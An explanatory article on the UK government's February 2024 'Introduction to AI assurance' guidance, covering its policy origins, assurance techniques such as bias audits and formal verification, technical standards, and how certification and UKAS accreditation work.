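# The UK government's "Introduction to AI assurance" guidance (February 2024)

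## How the guidance came about, 2021 to February 2024

*Introduction to AI assurance* is a British government guide to checking whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which existed until July 2026, published it on 12 February 2024 for newcomers in industry and among regulators. Following the guide is voluntary, and its closing recommendations are steps that an organisation "may want to consider". In his foreword, Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, singled out small and medium-sized firms as likely to find the field hard to navigate.

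The guide has seven numbered parts. The four main ones cover how assurance fits into government policy, the main concepts and the organisations involved, the techniques in practice, and the actions a firm can take. The other three are a foreword, an executive summary and a reading list. DSIT focused on concepts and left out most of the technical detail. It called the guide the first in a series and promised to keep it up to date.

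### What assurance means

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. An auditor examines a company's books and reports to the shareholders, who cannot inspect the books themselves and have reason not to rely on the directors' word alone. Cyber security and quality management later borrowed the term. In the guide, DSIT defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Measuring means gathering qualitative and numerical data on how the system functions. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a published standard. Communication can range from an internal dashboard to a public report, and DSIT thought it might in the long term include certification.

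The aim of AI assurance is justified trust. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit that later wrote the guidance under a new name, explained this idea by comparison with food shopping in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Suppose a shopper with a nut allergy picks up a jar of sauce. Trust is the shopper's belief that the sauce is safe, while trustworthiness depends on whether it actually contains nuts. The shopper's trust is justified when it rests on reliable evidence, such as a label that has to meet food standards. Without such evidence, the shopper might trust a sauce that makes them seriously ill or reject one that is safe.

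The CDEI saw some organisations holding back from useful AI systems because they doubted that the systems would work, and others risking harm by adopting systems they had not understood. It attributed this to an "information problem", how to evaluate the evidence about a system reliably, and a "communication problem", how to convey that evidence at the right level of detail to the people deciding whether to rely on the system.

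### The roadmap and the survey of industry

The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise on data and AI. In an April 2021 blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance*, the CDEI said that regulators, developers, executives and frontline staff increasingly needed to check AI tools, but often lacked the information or specialist knowledge to do so. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised a plan for AI assurance, which the CDEI published as a roadmap on 8 December.

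In the roadmap, the CDEI set a target of a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years. It found the existing ecosystem underdeveloped and wanted progress in six areas. Demand for assurance was limited and concentrated on risks to a firm's reputation. The market was fragmented and served mostly developers. There were many standards projects, but few produced measurement and management standards that assessors could use. Nobody had settled how assessors should become a profession. Only some regulators had turned their concerns about AI into requirements that a third party could check. Independent researchers had weak links with industry. The CDEI published a first guide to assurance techniques alongside the roadmap.

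A year later, *Industry temperature check* (2022) reported what firms had told the CDEI. The CDEI had held ministerial roundtables and a symposium with the trade body techUK, conducted interviews and run an online survey, focusing on recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Respondents picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector. Lack of knowledge and skills ranked high in all three sectors. Lack of demand ranked high in recruitment and vehicles and medium in finance, where regulatory uncertainty ranked high. The recruitment sample was smaller, and the CDEI warned that this might explain the sector's shorter list of barriers. Recruiters often bought their AI tools and assumed that the supplier had checked them. Many participants did not know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves.

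Participants also asked for operational guidance and a library of techniques with examples, both of which the government could supply without passing a law. The CDEI also recorded that participants named the need to comply with existing or expected regulation as a key driver of assurance, and that they hesitated to spend money on techniques that future rules might make irrelevant.

### The 2023 white paper

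The rules arrived in outline on 29 March 2023, in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). This white paper, a formal statement of government policy, set five principles for AI in every sector:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
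- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

DSIT did not put the principles into law, arguing that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. Instead, it asked existing regulators to apply the principles within their own fields and under their existing powers. It declined to create a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of the others. It expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop this plan if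 monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked.

The principles are very general goals. A recruitment firm told that its software must not discriminate unfairly would still not know which groups of applicants to compare, how large a gap in outcomes is acceptable or who should do the comparing. In the white paper, DSIT gave the example of an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would issue joint guidance on what fairness and transparency require in hiring, and the company would use technical standards and other tools to meet it. In the guide, DSIT described the principles as the "what" and said that assurance techniques and standards help with the "how".

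The firms that spoke to the CDEI in 2022 expected the European Union's AI Act to make some risk management and conformity assessment compulsory. British ministers had chosen not to legislate, so they needed another source of methods and evidence. Assurance offered one that did not require Parliament to foresee every use of AI. It would let a regulator or customer check a firm's statement that its system was fair. DSIT also relied on assurance tools for AI risks that, it acknowledged, might not clearly fall within any regulator's remit. It doubted that firms could meet the whole need in-house, so it looked to a market of outside assessors. Chris Philp, the minister who introduced the 2021 roadmap, had already called assurance a "market-based" way of managing AI risk and said that the coming white paper would feature it.

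### The Portfolio and the economic case

The white paper promised a collection of worked examples, and the CDEI, by then part of DSIT, launched the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques on 7 June 2023. The CDEI explained in *From principles to practice* (2023) that the Portfolio responded to a complaint in the industry survey that even firms wanting to assure their systems often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them. The CDEI gathered case studies from several sectors, at first with techUK's help, and matched each technique to the white paper's principles. Including a technique did not mean that the government endorsed it.

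Work on the AI assurance profession went on at the same time. The guide's reading list includes a 2023 piece on accreditation and certification that draws six lessons for the profession from other fields.

Ministers had two economic arguments for AI assurance. They expected it to build trust in AI, which would speed up adoption and bring growth; the CDEI cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add 10.3% to UK GDP between 2017 and 2030. They also expected assurance to become an industry in its own right, on the model of cyber security. The roadmap put the cyber security industry's full-time workforce in 2019 at 43,000 and its contribution to the British economy at nearly £4 billion.

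In the roadmap, that figure was the value of cyber security in a past year. By the Portfolio's launch, the CDEI was writing that an AI assurance ecosystem "could be worth nearly £4 billion", with no calculation beyond the comparison with cyber security. The guide's foreword again gave it as the value of cyber security, as an example of a mature assurance ecosystem. The comparison is loose because cyber security firms sell firewalls, monitoring and emergency response as well as audits, and the threat of attack gives their customers a reason to buy whether or not regulators are involved. The figure shows that an industry built partly on checking can grow large in Britain, but it is not a forecast for AI assurance.

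### The objection, and the government's reply

Critics asked why firms would pay for assurance. In its submission to the white paper consultation, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, called for legislation to make the principles mandatory and to compel organisations developing or using AI to publish risk assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made the case in more detail in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It supported assurance but feared that assurance could become a "point of failure" if policymakers overestimated what such a young market could catch. It proposed giving companies reasons to take part, such as conditions in public procurement or compulsory impact assessments in particular sectors.

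The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the statutory duty on regulators, but saw that it might achieve little by itself, because a regulator could discharge it by stating that it had considered the principles. The institute therefore asked for reports to Parliament against specified indicators, and for published data. The proposed duty would have bound regulators, and would have affected firms only if regulators then asked them for something. The best evidence on whether firms need such pressure came from within government, in the CDEI's 2022 survey, which had found weak demand for assurance and named compliance as a main reason for buying it.

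The government answered in the first week of February 2024, in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which shares its main title with the white paper. Most respondents had agreed that a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Around a third wanted further targeted legislation, while others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt innovation. DSIT replied that it would "not rush to legislate" and that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability". It kept the duty under review, asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April and gave regulators £10 million to build expertise. It conceded that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures and set out a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it changed nothing for a bank or recruiter deciding whether to commission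 an audit.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) responded on 7 February that the approach was "all eyes, no hands", because the government could now watch for risks but had not given itself the power to prevent them. It argued that only legally binding rules would give developers and users of AI an incentive to comply. In *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, PoliticsHome reported similar warnings from figures in the technology sector.

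There was less dispute about assurance itself. DSIT reported strong support for assurance techniques and technical standards, and said a small number of respondents also wanted statutory requirements for high-risk uses. It promised an introductory guide within the year and renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) to reflect the unit's work on tools for adopting AI responsibly. The guide came out days later. In *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024), the RTA presented it as a way to put the white paper's principles into practice.

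Firms had no duty to use AI assurance, so DSIT gave them commercial reasons to do so. It wrote in the guide that assurance can win customers' trust and protect a firm's reputation, and so bring a competitive advantage. Much of that passage repeats the CDEI's 2022 survey report almost word for word, but the CDEI had presented these points as the opinion of participants, some of whom sold assurance services. DSIT also advised organisations to build up their skills in anticipation of "likely future requirements". Two years earlier, uncertainty about those requirements had made firms reluctant to invest.

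## The six assurance techniques the guidance explains

An organisation that wants to assure an AI system must first decide what to examine. DSIT's guidance lists four possibilities: the training data, the model itself (such as GPT-4), the system through which people use the model (such as ChatGPT), and the wider context in which an organisation uses the system. That context includes effects on individuals and groups, and the balance of liabilities between users and organisations.

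Checking only one of these can miss a fault in another. In software that shortlists job applicants, for example, the hiring decisions in the training data may reflect past prejudice, or the model may penalise career breaks too heavily. The system may also set the pass mark too high, and recruiters may never open a rejected application. An audit of the model alone would not detect the high pass mark or the unread applications.

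The three steps of measuring, evaluating and communicating apply to all four. For the shortlisting software, an assessor would count who passes and collect documents on its design, compare the results with a benchmark, and report to the people who must decide whether to use it. DSIT recommended qualitative methods for uncertain or subjective matters, such as effects on society, and quantitative methods for matters an assessor can measure objectively. It put conformity with a legal requirement in the quantitative group, which is doubtful for areas such as discrimination law, where the outcome often depends on a court's judgement.

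DSIT wrote that there would "never be a silver bullet" and that organisations should combine techniques. Low-risk uses could rely on fewer techniques, while high-risk uses needed "a more robust combination". DSIT did not define high risk or specify which techniques to combine, so each firm has to judge how much checking its own product needs.

The guide covers six techniques, each with a short example about an unnamed company. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists eight, leaving out risk assessment and adding impact evaluation, certification and performance testing.

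### Risk assessment and impact assessment

In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies what could go wrong. In DSIT's example, an online education platform is considering using AI to personalise the videos it shows. Staff raise concerns in workshops and answer detailed questionnaires. The company's internal auditors then quantify the risks and write an internal report, which managers use to plan how to reduce the risks. A firm can do all this before it has a working system. But the assessment includes only the risks that staff can foresee, and nobody in the example consults the learners. The auditors also estimate the risks without measuring how the system behaves.

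An impact assessment is used to anticipate how a system might affect people and the environment. DSIT's example is a waste company that plans to use AI for sorting. During planning, the company adapts a publicly available toolkit, whose questionnaire covers environmental effects, fairness, transparency and inclusivity. It records why it wants the system and what the consequences might be, then publishes the results with its proposed mitigations. Outsiders can then challenge its predictions, but only an impact evaluation, done once the system is in use, can show whether they were right.

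The guide is inconsistent about who should do an impact assessment. In a summary table, DSIT listed the provider as a conformity assessment body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, but in the same column it gave the benchmark as "(self) assessment" against a toolkit. A firm assessing itself is not an independent body, and the waste company example fits only self-assessment.

DSIT also overstated a legal duty. It wrote that all systems using personal data must have a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), puts the duty on the organisation that controls the data, and only where the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically requires a DPIA in three cases:

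- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to DSIT's version. The ICO advises in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that AI will trigger the duty "in the vast majority of cases", but that organisations must decide case by case and document their reasoning if they find no high risk. Its list of processing that needs a DPIA includes innovative technology such as AI when another risk factor is present. DSIT's rule would therefore rarely mislead a firm that uses AI to make decisions about people. A shop that uses AI to correct misspelt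 customer addresses also processes personal data, but may well have no duty to do a DPIA.

### Bias audit

A bias audit tests whether a system's inputs or outputs are unfairly skewed. In DSIT's example, a growing company has built its own system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the model is more likely to pass candidates from a certain area, and helps the developers reduce the bias.

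DSIT warned that home addresses may correlate with "other protected characteristics" such as ethnicity, age or disability. The word "other" is a mistake, because an address is not a protected characteristic. According to Acas, the workplace advice service, the law on indirect discrimination covers eight characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The auditor in the example has found a difference between areas but has not yet measured whether it disadvantages any of these groups.

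These invented figures show how it could. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each of two areas and 500 from each of two ethnic groups.

| Applicants who pass | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 240 of 400 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| Group Y | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Both groups | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

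Group Y's pass rate divided by group X's is 36 ÷ 54, or 0.67. Yet within each area, the two groups pass at the same rate. The gap arises because 80% of group X live in Area A, compared with 20% of group Y. Multiplying this difference by the difference between the areas' pass rates gives the size of the gap, (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The model does not need to know anyone's ethnicity to produce this gap, so deleting ethnicity from the data would not change it. Deleting addresses might not help either, if the model can infer the area from an applicant's school.

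The ratio is evidence of only one part of an indirect discrimination claim, the group's disadvantage. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly if it applies the same criterion to everyone, the criterion puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, it puts the person complaining at that disadvantage, and the employer cannot justify it. The section sets no numerical threshold, so neither a ratio of 0.67 nor one of 0.85 automatically determines whether the sift is lawful. The number of applicants also matters. With 50 in each group, 27 and 18 passes would give a ratio of 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100.

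An employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. *Indirect Discrimination UK*, a guide for employers by the law firm DavidsonMorris, includes this defence in its definition of indirect discrimination. An employer might justify preferring nearby applicants for a job repairing hospital equipment at short notice, but would struggle to do so for a job done from home.

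Section 19A, added to the Act on 1 January 2024, complicates the audit further. The law firm Foot Anstey explains in *Indirect discrimination* that someone who lacks the protected characteristic may now be able to claim if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage. In the invented example, members of group X who live in Area B might have a claim, and an auditor who compared only the two ethnic groups would miss them.

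A system can also be unfair without breaking equality law. Macdonald, Ahamat and Weller (2021), presenting the CDEI's review of algorithmic bias, noted that only some forms of bias amount to unlawful discrimination. If both ethnic groups were spread evenly across the two areas and Area B was poorer, the sift might be unfair to poorer applicants, but poverty is not a protected characteristic. An auditor's approval also cannot make a sift lawful, because interpreting the law is for the courts, as the government said in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. The same answer said that the key test is how the employer acts, not which tools it uses.

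### Questionable measures in governance tools

The United States has a numerical rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The invented sift, at 67%, would fail. American enforcement agencies use the rule as a first check, and smaller differences can also count as adverse impact. Developers have nevertheless built the 80% threshold into fairness software that people use outside recruitment and the United States.

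In *Risky Analysis*, a study for the public-interest research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) searched AI governance tools for the rule and for SHAP and LIME, two methods of explaining a model's output. LIME varies an input slightly and fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Tim Miller, a computer scientist they interviewed, considered LIME unstable and inappropriate for explaining machine-learning models, and considered SHAP limited.

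Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 tools and related documents, mainly from governments and multilateral bodies. Of these, 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18, or just under 39%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three measures.

A tool counted even if it only mentioned one of the measures. Chile's standard bidding terms counted because they named LIME as a possible explanation method. Singapore's financial regulator also counted, although it warned in one document that such methods "may themselves introduce bias". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue counted as one tool, although 15 of its entries featured the measures. Kaye and Dixon based their objections to the measures on published research and did not test whether any of the seven tools had caused harm.

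DSIT omitted these qualifications when it cited the study in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It wrote that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, and presented this as evidence that some assurance tools on the market are ineffective. Kaye and Dixon studied a small, selected group of mostly official tools, so their percentage is not an estimate for commercial tools.

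The one British tool among the 18, a data protection risk toolkit, was not among the seven. But DSIT recommends the OECD catalogue in the Portfolio as a "one-stop-shop", so a British firm following that advice could unknowingly adopt a threshold from American employment guidelines.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, saw a similar problem in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Britain Launches £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge To Tackle AI Discriminations* quoted him as saying that most tools for auditing bias came from the United States and did not fit British law. DSIT responded with the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which it ran with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and support from the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The Open University, one of the winners, reported that DSIT funded four of 75 submissions.

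The Challenge ended in March 2025. In DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the department put the grants at over £465,000.

Coefficient Systems' project was the closest to the guide's recruitment example. Its team gave nine large language models sets of eight CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicant's name. Each model ranked the CVs for four jobs, 200 times per job. The team found racial and gender bias that varied by job. One model tended to favour women and black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering post. Auditing a system for one job may therefore reveal little about its bias in another. Because only the names differed, the test would not have detected the preference for Area A in the invented sift.

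King's College London examined Foresight, a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using over 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model performed worse for patients with little documentation, including younger patients and those with short stays. It also neglected laboratory results and vital signs, and women were under-represented in its training data. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and it then performed consistently across records of different lengths. Clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases. Their agreement is weak evidence that the team removed the gender bias, because the ICO traced that bias to past underdiagnosis of women.

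The Open University studied its own system for predicting how students will do, which supports over 200,000 students. The team chose two fairness measures. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' rates of receiving a given prediction, which is 18 percentage points in the invented sift. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly predicts an outcome for people in each group who actually have it. The team found gender and disability bias that varied between modules. In focus groups, tutors generally trusted the system's alerts, but their training and professional judgement helped stop them relying on these uncritically.

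The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text, and found no significant disparity between text about the Global North and the Global South. But it found that adding a strongly positive statement or large figures could change the model's rating. DSIT nevertheless concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. The Turing team's main finding is better described as unreliability than bias, and someone could exploit that unreliability to mislead investors.

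DSIT also identified two obstacles that the guide's example leaves out. The first is that organisations often lack the demographic data an audit needs. Without ethnicity records, the auditor of the invented sift could calculate pass rates by area but not by ethnic group. Made-up CVs avoid the need for such data, but they cannot show how real applicants fare. The second obstacle is legal, because correcting bias by favouring a disadvantaged group may count as positive discrimination.

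### Compliance audit and conformity assessment

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the rules that apply to it. In DSIT's example, a British manufacturer that uses AI in production plans to sell a new product abroad. An outside firm reviews its products and processes against internal policies and legal requirements. The manufacturer also buys software that gives its developers information about the rules in each market. These steps help it understand how well it complies. However, a product can pass the audit and still cause a harm that no law or policy covers.

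Conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or system meets specified requirements. In DSIT's example, a large technology company uses an accredited certification body, whose scheme sets out the requirements and how to check them. The scheme covers the company's management system as well as its products, to give customers confidence that later production will also conform. The company receives certificates that are valid for a limited time.

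DSIT was unclear about whether the assessor has to be independent. It first defined conformity assessment as the work of an independent person or organisation, then wrote that the need for a third party depends on the level of risk. Even a certificate from an independent assessor covers only the scheme's requirements. A developer can also change an AI model after the assessor has tested it, so a scheme has to specify which changes require a new assessment.

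### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement. A proof can cover every input in a defined range, whereas a test tries only some of the possible inputs. In DSIT's example, a bank updates a model that helps assess mortgage applications and hires a consultancy to verify it before use. The consultants report any errors or risk factors they find.

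A formal verification proof covers only the requirements that someone has expressed mathematically. DSIT's claim that formal verification catches every possible risk or error before a bank starts using a model is therefore too strong.

Some useful requirements for a small mortgage model are easy to write. The bank could ask for proof that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal, and that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision. A model that does not use sex as an input meets the second requirement automatically, even if it uses other information that stands in for sex, as address stood in for ethnicity in the invented sift. Neither proof would show that the model predicts defaults accurately.

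Neural networks are harder to verify, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But Kaye and Dixon cite an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including transformers, the design behind large language models. A typical robustness requirement is that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within a small distance of x, where f(x) is the model's decision for input x. Proving this shows that small changes to x will not alter the decision, but the decision may still be wrong.

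Large language models raised a further problem in 2025 and 2026 because some properties people want to prove have no agreed mathematical definition. For example, a bank using one to advise borrowers would want proof that it never gives misleading or discriminatory advice, but neither term has such a definition. More powerful proof software can speed up the calculation, but people still have to decide what to prove. The four Challenge teams relied on statistical tests, experiments and human review. For the mortgage model, verification could supplement a bias audit and performance tests but not replace them.

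### The five actions for organisations

DSIT ended the guide with five preparatory steps for organisations to consider. None involves applying one of the six techniques to a particular system.

1. Consider existing regulations. Britain had no AI statute, but AI systems still had to comply with the UK GDPR, the Equality Act and the rules of their industry.
2. Build up skills. DSIT recommended workbooks from the Alan Turing Institute and online courses from the AI Standards Hub, a government-supported body that helps organisations to use and develop standards.
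3. Review internal governance and risk management, so that staff can report problems quickly and people with enough authority can act on them. DSIT suggested the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
4. Look out for new guidance from regulators on how the white paper's five principles apply in each sector.
5. Consider helping to develop technical standards, for instance through the British Standards Institution. DSIT particularly wanted small and medium-sized firms to take part because they were under-represented.

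## Standards, certification and accreditation

DSIT wanted firms to help write technical standards because it saw standards as the basis of assurance. In the guide, it argued that standards let customers trust an assessor's evidence and conclusions, and that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

In the invented recruitment sift, one auditor might compare the two ethnic groups across all 1,000 applicants, find that group Y passes at 0.67 times the rate of group X, and report bias. Another might compare the groups within each area, find identical pass rates, and report no bias. Both calculations are correct. If neither auditor followed a published method, the employer has no agreed way to choose between their conclusions.

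### The five kinds of standard

DSIT described global technical standards as "agreed ways of doing things". Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develop them by consensus among industry, academics and others. The guide lists five kinds:

- Foundational and terminological standards define a shared vocabulary, so that people who write "bias" mean the same thing.
- Interface and architecture standards set common protocols and formats, for instance so that one system can read another's data.
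- Measurement and test methods provide ways to evaluate properties such as safety or security.
- Process, management and governance standards describe how an organisation should run itself, including its internal controls.
- Product and performance requirements set criteria and thresholds that a product or service must meet.

Only product and performance requirements state what result is good enough. The other kinds of standard could help the two auditors agree on the figure of 0.67, but not on whether the employer may use the sift.

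### The standards for a bias audit

DSIT used the bias audit as an example of how standards support an assurance technique. It wrote that its diagram covered each kind of standard, but the diagram leaves out one kind, interface and architecture standards. For the other four kinds, DSIT posed questions and named documents that could help answer them.

| Kind of standard | DSIT's questions, in brief | Documents named |
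|---|---|---|
| Foundational and terminological | What do "bias" and "fairness" mean here, and what are we measuring? | IEEE P7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Process, management and governance | How does the organisation make sure that it innovates fairly and responsibly? | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Measurement and test methods | Which methods and metrics measure the bias? | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
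| Product and performance requirements | What result is acceptable for safe deployment? Is some bias acceptable? | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |

ISO publishes the ISO/IEC documents jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEEE is an engineers' professional association that also writes standards. DSIT presented the five documents as examples of the types of standards "that are available", but two of them were still drafts in February 2024:

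- ISO/IEC TR 24027 was available. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers the sources of bias and ways to measure it, and remains current.
- ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, had been available for a year.
- ISO/IEC 42001 was eight weeks old. ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It remains current, and Europe adopted it as a regional standard in 2026, with a Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), following in May.
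- ISO/IEC TS 12791 was a draft. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) came out that October.
- IEEE P7003 was also a draft, as the "P", for project, indicates. IEEE (2025) approved it in December 2024 and published it the next month as IEEE 7003-2024, which is still active.

A firm looking for DSIT's measurement or performance standards in February 2024 would therefore have found only TR 24027. It is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. A technical specification such as TS 12791 can set requirements, but ISO uses that format when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not expected soon. Of the four ISO/IEC documents, only 42001 and 23894 are full international standards, and a firm can be certified only against 42001 because 23894 gives guidance rather than requirements.

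For help, DSIT referred readers to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub runs courses, does research, encourages British organisations to help draft standards, and keeps a database of them. The Hub's entry for TS 12791 dates its draft stage to August 2023 and its publication to 31 October 2024.

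### How much bias is acceptable

None of the five documents answers DSIT's last question with a number.

DSIT referred readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027 for the meanings of "bias" and "fairness". The report defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others, which is much broader than discrimination. A classifier needs some bias in this sense, because without it every input would receive the same label. Rejecting all job applicants would be unbiased, but qualified applicants would think it unfair. The report leaves fairness undefined because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature".

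The report also describes several metrics, including equality of opportunity and demographic parity, the two ideas of fairness that the Open University applied to its own system. A system can meet one and fail the other. For example, if past disadvantage has left one group with fewer qualifications, a sift could treat equally suitable people alike and still pass the groups at different rates. ISO/IEC advised organisations to be open about their priorities when choosing a metric.

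ISO/IEC TS 12791 goes further in its final draft, which went to a vote in June 2024. Before evaluating a system, an organisation must set its own tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning how reliably the system gives correct results, and must justify its choice. Criteria for outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum rate of false positives. If the system is less often correct for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

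An employer could meet a tolerance for correctness and still use the invented sift. If it counts a result as correct when it matches past recruiters' decisions, and those recruiters also preferred Area A, the model's results might match equally often for both ethnic groups while group Y passes at 0.67 times the rate of group X. Another clause in the draft might catch this, because it requires organisations to consider groups at risk even when the data does not identify their members. This can expose stand-ins for group membership, such as home addresses. The draft also requires suppliers to disclose, within legal limits, features of their systems that could affect bias. That would help the recruiters in the CDEI's 2022 survey, who had assumed that suppliers had checked their tools. The draft applies only to classification and regression, so it would cover a pass-or-fail sift but not a chatbot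 that writes to applicants.

IEEE 7003 is also about process. IEEE says the standard includes criteria for choosing validation data, guidelines on the limits within which an algorithm should operate, and ways to stop users misreading its output. According to its working group, the standard centres on a "bias profile", which separates useful from harmful bias. Neither description mentions a numerical limit. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 deal with management and risk.

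There are good reasons not to set a universal threshold. The Equality Act sets none, and America's four-fifths rule shows how a threshold can spread to settings it was never meant for. But without one, an auditor can check only that an employer set a tolerance in advance, justified it and met it, so two employers with very different tolerances could both pass.

### From the standards body to UKAS

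For ISO/IEC 42001, the checking works in three steps:

1. ISO and IEC write the requirements for firms that develop, provide or use AI. BSI, as the national standards body, represents British interests in international standards work.
2. A certification body audits a firm against those requirements and issues a certificate if the firm meets them.
3. UKAS assesses the certification body and accredits it if it is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* names two standards for this step: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.

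UKAS accredits the organisations that offer certification, testing, inspection and calibration. It does not certify the firm or test its AI. DSIT confused these roles by listing the four services as "offered by UKAS".

BSI helps to write standards and also earns money by certifying firms against them, through its certification business, BSI Assurance UK. This makes UKAS's check on impartiality more important.

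An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a firm's management system, which includes its leadership, risk management, operational controls and procedures for improvement. It does not certify any particular AI product. A recruitment firm could hold one while selling an AI tool for sifting applicants, if it had assessed the tool's risks and followed its own procedures. Product certification would test the tool against set requirements, as in the guide's example of conformity assessment. The UK government left certification of AI products out of its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, referring to it only as something that might emerge.

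Publicity for the certificates can blur this difference. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) described certification as independent assurance that manufacturers' "AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". A certifier has checked how the manufacturers manage those systems, but may not have tested any of them.

### Why UKAS cannot accredit "assurance as a service"

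DSIT used the phrase "assurance as a service" for professional services firms' work helping clients put good governance into practice. It wrote that UKAS cannot accredit these firms because UKAS may also review their clients' services, which would create a conflict of interest. For example, if UKAS had accredited a consultancy that advised a testing laboratory on its procedures, UKAS would have a reason to find the advice sound when it assessed the laboratory.

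A similar conflict arises when one firm both advises and certifies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems, because they could end up auditing their own advice.

Because of this exclusion, a small business hiring a consultancy has no UKAS accreditation to look for. In the roadmap, the UK government suggested that assurance firms could instead have their management systems certified by an accredited body. Certification would be evidence that a consultancy is well run, but weaker evidence of the quality of its bias audits.

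### The table of techniques and providers

DSIT summarised how techniques, providers and yardsticks fit together in a table with three examples.

| What the organisation wants to show | Technique | Provider | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| It governs AI well internally | Conformity assessment | UKAS-accredited conformity assessment body | Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 |
| It understands the risks of AI it is buying | Algorithmic impact assessment | UKAS-accredited conformity assessment body | "(Self) assessment" against a proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit |
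| The AI it builds or buys follows data protection rules | Compliance audit | Third-party assurance provider | UK GDPR |

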